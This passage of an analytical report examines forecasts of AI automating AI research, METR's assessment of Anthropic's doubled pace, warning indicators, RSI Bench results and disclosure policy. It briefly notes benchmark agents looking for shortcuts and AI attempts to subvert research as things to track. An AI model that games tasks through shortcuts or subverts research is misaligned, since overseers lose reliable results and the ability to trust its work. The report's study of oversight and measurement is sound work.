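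A sceptic can accept a doubling time of five months for now and still reject the forecast by arguing that the multiplier will reach a ceiling. In METR's model, AI's share of the tasks approaches 100%. In the full AI Futures model, the curve for coding is heading above 100%, so AI eventually does all of it. If people always had to do a quarter of the work, the multiplier could never exceed 4, and neither milestone in the table would arrive. A multiplier of 1.5 today is compatible with either a rise to 20 or a ceiling just above 1.5. Flat output figures can't distinguish between the two unless they also show how the multiplier is changing.

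### How METR's assessment changed the forecasts

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times as its view of AI's present usefulness changed. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed smaller speedups before that point. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August their medians were November 2027 and January 2030.

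METR's assessment led to a larger change. Using it, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI is currently speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. All of its authors now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Reaching it requires more capable AI than automating coding does.

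They used several methods to estimate the date:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| AI's skill at choosing research, extended at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speedup added by each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Automation levels of Anthropic's R&D tasks, extended | late 2027 |
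| Speedups reported by staff, extended | mid-2028 |

The first method applies Bayes' theorem to whole simulations. The forecasters run the model with many combinations of parameters and discard the runs that don't match the observation. But even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of runs would have reached a factor of 1.7 or more by November. When so few runs remain, the model's structure may be wrong, and discarding runs can't correct that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

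Nearly all of the methods use METR's assessment or Anthropic's own data, which also makes their agreement weaker evidence. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the factor to match would be below 1.45 and the first method would give a later date.

Estimates of AI's contribution have swung widely. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research. Before METR's assessment, the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, the speedup was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that time. In November, the group put the speedup five months ahead of the scenario. AI improved in between, but such a large swing also suggests that nobody had measured the speedup well.

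### What the current forecasts predict

If AI already makes researchers about ten times as fast, Cotra calculates that further speedups from better models could lead to superintelligence within a year. She calls this extrapolation naive, and it holds only if the acceleration compounds. Based on TasteVal's estimates, this feedback probably can't sustain itself while companies still rely heavily on human researchers.

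Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has given a personal estimate of around 60% for the chance of fully autonomous self-improvement by the end of 2028. In October, he wrote in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) that the early stages of the singularity had evidently begun, citing AI's work at the frontier of science. He sees internal data that outsiders don't, but he also has a stake in the company.

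Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a probability of just under 30% for full automation of AI research by the same date. The previous estimate was 15%, and it rose partly because AI had become much better at huge software tasks whose results are easy to check. The new estimate predates METR's assessment, so a more recent one might be higher.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The panel estimated when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

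| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, if acceleration compounds | METR's doubled pace |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | METR's assessment and several models |
| Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly by end of 2027 | Anthropic's automation data |
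| Clark | Fully autonomous self-improvement | 60% by end of 2028 | Personal judgement |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | Just under 30% by end of 2028 | Progress on large software tasks |
| METR | 99% automation of AI research | Median 2032 | Eight-parameter model |
| Expert panel | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2050, if this century | Judgement in April and May 2026 |
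| Superforecasters | Same as the expert panel | Median 2047, if this century | Judgement in April and May 2026 |

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different milestones. AI could take over AI research years before it outperforms good lawyers and doctors, so Clark and the panel could both be right. Wording alone can also move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

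Some of the disagreement is real, though. Clark and Redwood Research forecast almost the same thing for the same date, but one probability is twice the other. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The panel forecast a similar milestone, and the typical panellist expected it about 20 years later. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical breakthroughs and METR's assessment, but many members would still have to revise their forecasts a great deal to agree with Lifland and colleagues.

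Sarma and colleagues note that even people who have similar training, work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about when such AI will arrive. Too few of the forecast dates have passed to show whose judgement is best. The filtered AI Futures model's date of February 2027 is one of the first that can be checked.

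## Indicators that could give early warning of a feedback loop

Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, so it matters how soon anyone could tell that this had begun. The first signs would probably be companies using their staff and chips differently and handing more work to agents, followed by better algorithms and then better models. Earlier signs leave more time to react but are weaker evidence, because a company can change how it works without getting faster.

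*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators and discusses how hard each would be to collect and how reluctant companies would be to share it. The table sorts the main ones by their place in the process.

| Indicator | When it moves | How a company could distort it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time | When people change how they work | Relabel activities | The company |
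| Spending on chips and agents, compared with staff | When budgets change | Reclassify what chips do | The company, and outsiders roughly |
| Work delegated to AI | When staff trust agents with more | Delegate easy jobs, or redefine supervision | The company |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Before the next model is finished | Choose favourable tests | The company, and outsiders after release |
| Capability | When a model is finished | Train for the benchmarks, or hold models back | The company, and everyone after release |

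### Staff, chips and money

Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to sort researchers' on-screen work into categories such as writing code, analysing results or checking an agent's work. A shift from doing research to instructing and checking agents would be an early sign of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from a screen, and staff might object to the surveillance. The shift also wouldn't prove that research had sped up, because an engineer who spends half the week prompting agents may be building unnecessary dashboards.

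Budgets can change just as early. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on research staff and $6 billion on computation, so computation takes 75% of its research budget. If it spends another $2 billion on running research agents, computation's share rises to 80%, but the share would rise by the same amount if that money went to a bigger training run. Spending on running agents is therefore more informative than total spending on computation. It also matters for whether the loop can sustain itself, since on TasteVal's figures the loop could do so soon after companies stop relying on human researchers.

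A fall in the number of researchers would probably come too late to give early warning. Chan and colleagues point out that people can become more valuable as long as some of the work still needs them. If agents do nine tenths of the work, each person's time supports ten times as much research. A company then has good reason to keep hiring until agents can do nearly everything.

Outsiders can watch the price of renting chips. If agents did work worth $50 an hour and there were too few chips to run them all, companies would bid up rents. In spring 2026, an Nvidia H100 cost about $2 an hour to rent, although Todd estimated that one chip could run ten AI workers of GPT-5's ability. Rents usually fall by about 30% a year, but they had just risen by 30% in four months. AI companies can't easily manipulate this price, but it also rises when their customers want more computing or factories make fewer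 chips, so it is a better sign of demand for AI than of faster research.

Revenue is also hard to fake, but its growth is easy to misread. By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Combined growth can accelerate like this even if no company's growth rate changes. Suppose one company has revenue of $90 million and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another has $10 million and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up an increasing share of the total.

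### Work that people have handed over

Anthropic reports that in August 2026, AI completed 26% of the company's internal AI R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites these figures as evidence of rapid automation. Two figures aren't enough to predict how the share will grow. If it keeps rising by five percentage points a month, it will reach 100% in late 2027. But the ratio of work done this way to all other work rose about 35-fold in those five months, and if it does so again in the next five, the share will be 92% in January 2027.

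The share also depends on what counts as high-level supervision, and a company can raise it by delegating many small jobs. Companies have reason to overstate it to impress customers and investors, or to understate it if a high figure would cross a safety threshold.

In *Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton report that Ajeya Cotra prefers to ask what fraction of pull requests AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. If AI writes 95% of a company's code but people still read every line, their reading speed limits the work. That limit goes away once people neither write nor read most changes. At the software firm He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests already had no human review in April 2026.

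Delegating decisions to AI may matter more than having it write code. AISI wrote on 30 November that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Chan and colleagues would use a short survey whenever a company approves a major decision, such as starting a large training run, to ask whether AI proposed the options and whether people adopted its recommendation without much change. They would also track which actions agents may take without approval. If AI plays a growing part in such decisions while people find more defects in its work, that is a reason for concern even if research hasn't sped up.

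Epoch AI has proposed a more detailed way to track automation. It lists over sixty tasks in a leading AI company's research, such as watching a training run and catching problems, and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The standard database of American occupations is much too coarse for this, with entries as vague as analysing problems to develop computer solutions. Companies could use the list to sort records of how their staff use AI, and forecasters could repeat the ratings over time.

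The ratings are subjective, and a simple average of them would be misleading because some tasks take more time than others. If agents fully automate 54 of 60 tasks and the other six took up 10% of researchers' time, research can become at most ten times as fast. If those six took up 30%, the limit is 3.3 times. A list based on human work may also miss the change entirely. Epoch AI notes that AI systems doing research might not need to write each other memos, and might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research.

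### Algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures results instead of activity. Chan and colleagues define the indicator as the yearly reduction in the computation needed to reach a given score. Companies test new methods on small models before they use them in a large one, so they can see progress speed up in this indicator before the next large model is finished.

Larger training runs can also raise the measure without any new ideas. In a comparison that Chan and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs that used 30 times as much computation. Needing less computation to reach an old standard also doesn't guarantee that the best models are improving faster.

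Algorithmic efficiency may offer the best combination of early and solid evidence, but the public can't see it. Chan and colleagues thought companies would be only slightly or moderately reluctant to publish this indicator, since leading companies could use it as an advertisement. But in November, Anthropic removed estimates of algorithmic progress from METR's assessment.

### How long a faster trend takes to show

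A capability index measures the outcome most directly, but it is the last indicator to change and its scores are noisy. Suppose a company finishes a new model every two months, and an index has been rising by 1.25 points a month, with scores scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of 3 points. The index's rate of increase then doubles to 2.5 points a month. An analyst fits a new line to the scores of models finished since the change, starting with one finished that day, and compares its slope with the old slope, which she treats as known.

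The standard error of the new slope is

SE = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where *σ* is the scatter, *tᵢ* the month in which each model appeared and *t̄* the average of those months. After six months, she has models from months 0, 2, 4 and 6. Their average is 3, so the sum under the root is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, and the standard error is 3/√20, or 0.67 points a month. The true increase of 1.25 points a month is 1.9 times as large.

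| Months since the pace doubled | Models | Standard error (points a month) | Increase in slope, in standard errors | Progress since then, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.9 | 12 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.47 | 2.6 | 16 |
| 12 | 7 | 0.28 | 4.4 | 24 |

An analyst who raises the alarm only when the measured increase exceeds two standard errors has a 45% chance of doing so at six months and a 99% chance after a year. By then the company has made progress that would have taken one or two years at the old pace.

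In practice, detection would take longer. If she has to estimate the old slope from 18 months of earlier models, the increase after a year falls from 4.4 to 3.8 standard errors. She also wouldn't know when the pace changed, and if she tries many dates, some will suggest an acceleration by chance. Smaller changes take longer to detect, and if progress became only 30% faster, the increase would take about 16 months to reach two standard errors.

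Outsiders lose more time if they see each model only when the company releases it. At the doubled pace, a three-month wait puts them behind by another six months of progress at the old pace. Cotra therefore suggests that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months.

Making scores more precise would help more than collecting them more often. If a new model came out every month instead of every two months, the increase after six months would be 2.2 standard errors instead of 1.9. Halving the scatter in the scores instead would raise it to 3.7. Broader tests that are less sensitive to a few faulty questions might therefore shorten the delay more than additional models would.

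The example also assumes that the pace doubles once and then stays constant. In a strengthening feedback loop, the pace would keep increasing, so the company would make more progress during the same delay. AISI warns that such speedups could outpace efforts to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safety measures.

### Research benchmarks as warnings

Benchmarks made up of AI research tasks could give earlier warning than a general index because they test the skills that would drive the feedback loop. But many of them are now too easy for strong models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on that report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)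 reports from METR's tests of public models that the skills needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In spring, Todd estimated a time horizon of about 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but the longest task in the test took 30 hours. Such a test can show that a model has passed the top of the scale, but not by how much.

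Agents still score well below the maximum on RSI Bench, which the data company Scale AI published on 2 December. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data and designing model architectures. An agent starts with a working baseline and has up to 12 hours of H100 time to improve it. Its score on a hidden test is the share of the gap it closes between the baseline and the best theoretically possible result.

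GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 13 models, closing an average of 29.7% of the gap over three attempts per task. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas and looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them, hasn't arrived.

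This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast. METR measured what people and AI achieved together over a year, while RSI Bench measures what an agent achieves alone with a few hours of computing. An agent can save a researcher weeks of coding without being able to find a better training method by itself. The low pre-training scores also fit what Anthropic researchers told METR, which was that AI has a limited independent role in the most important parts of training.

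The scoring can also make useful progress look small. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and some tasks treat a loss of zero as the theoretical best, though no model can reach it because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.3, of which 1.7 is unavoidable, and doubling the training computation reduces the rest by 10%. Even a perfect model would close only 48% of the gap to zero. An agent that closed 6.2% would cut the loss to about 3.1, which would otherwise take 2.5 times as much computation. An AI company would very much welcome that improvement if it carried over to its largest models.

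The benchmark's announcement gives no scores for human researchers, so 29.7% could be better or worse than an expert would score with the same time and chips. The result is good evidence against a loop that already runs without people, but it is little help in estimating how much AI speeds people up.

Changes in the score may be a more useful warning than its level. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 4.8 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about a month earlier and which scored 24.9%. That gain could be noise, because if the gap between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap would have a standard error of 3 points. A large jump on the pre-training tasks would be more alarming, because it would mean agents had improved at the part of model development where they now help least.

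### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules the company sets for itself, includes a formal threshold for accelerated progress. According to Cotra, the threshold has two conditions as of July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI caused this, rather than faster growth in computation or other inputs.

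In August, Anthropic publicly reported a speedup below twofold (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). But in its 5 November review, METR thought the company might already have crossed that threshold by mid-July. That same week, Anthropic's share prospectus stated that the company "may imminently meet" it. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

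The policy's wording allows this disagreement. METR got its ratio of 1.9 by dividing the recent pace of 29 points a year by an earlier average of about 15, but the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate. If that was 17 points a year, the ratio is 1.7. METR's conclusion is also about tasks with clear goals, whereas the policy is about overall capabilities.

It is also unclear how much of the doubling AI must have caused. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has multiplied the pace by only 1.67. That meets the threshold if total progress must double with AI as a plausible main cause, but not if AI must double the pace by itself. Cotra's description fits the first reading better.

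The word "expect" supports a finding that Anthropic has met the threshold, because a company that expects to double its pace soon has arguably met it already, even if its measurements are still below 2. "May imminently meet" is only slightly weaker than "expect". A prospectus also has a different purpose from a safety report, since investors can sue a company that fails to warn them of a risk.

Even a perfectly worded yes-or-no rule wouldn't work well near 2, because a small change in the evidence could change the official answer from no to yes. Suppose the estimated ratio has a standard error of 0.3, slightly less than METR's interval implies. If all true values seemed equally likely beforehand, an estimate of 1.9 means a 37% chance that the true ratio is above 2, and an estimate of 2.1 means a 63% chance.

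The burden of proof makes a larger difference. If the company acts only when it is 95% sure that the ratio is above 2, it will wait for an estimate of about 2.5. If it acts as soon as it can no longer be 95% sure that the ratio is below 2, it will act at about 1.5. If the estimate rises by 0.1 a month, the second rule triggers ten months before the first. METR calls the threshold an early warning, and the second rule makes more sense for that purpose. Under that rule, Anthropic's central estimate in August, just below 2, was already high enough to act on. If a company regularly published its estimate and range, outsiders could also assess them before either rule triggered.

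### What outsiders can see

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held an expert workshop on AI R&D automation. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI*, found that the available data came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Governments had recently passed some transparency rules for advanced AI, but these did not focus on signs of automated research.

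Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three kinds of public measure: how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computation. It gives the company's current figures for all three. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor such figures. These evaluators could check how Anthropic decides what counts as delegated work, which would help with the main weakness of self-reported indicators.

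How much the public learns from evaluators depends on the terms they work under. In September, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, based mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, plus a few tests METR ran itself. Anthropic could edit the text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report. The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything, but it did neither.

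For the November assessment, METR saw far more evidence, and Anthropic redacted far more. But METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also listed which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore at least know that hidden evidence exists and that METR relied on it.

Anthropic says it made the redactions because the details could speed up its rivals, a reason that is stronger for some indicators than for others. A training method that makes models more efficient is directly useful to a competitor, while the share of pull requests that no person has read is much less useful, though it might embarrass the company. Confidentiality is therefore a weak reason to withhold most indicators of delegated work.

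Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report more sensitive indicators confidentially to governments, possibly with industry-wide figures published. They consider this promising for the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, how companies divide their computation, and the share of spending that goes to computation. But industry-wide figures may reveal individual companies' data, because there are few leading companies. If the published average for two companies is 40% and one knows that its own figure is 20%, it can work out that the other's is 60%. Cotra expects that outsiders could often guess individual figures too.

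She is also sceptical of giving the figures only to a government agency. A small agency with few technical staff might read the evidence too slowly, and the public might not believe its alarm without seeing the data. Experts are still learning which indicators matter, so she thinks they need to debate them publicly. Her objections are good reasons to publish what companies can safely share, but they don't rule out confidential reporting for the rest, since an agency would learn something even from a redacted estimate of algorithmic progress. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence, which would not require the company's consent.

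Even with better access, experts might still disagree. CSET found that they make different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same data can seem to confirm opposite views. It concluded that an extreme acceleration might be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance. Forecasts can help, and Cotra favours surveys in which experts predict specific indicators and explain their reasoning. For example, someone who expects human judgement to limit research could predict that the share of work Anthropic delegates will level off below 50%. If the share reaches 80% and models improve no faster, people are still limiting the pace, but at a different point than the forecaster expected.
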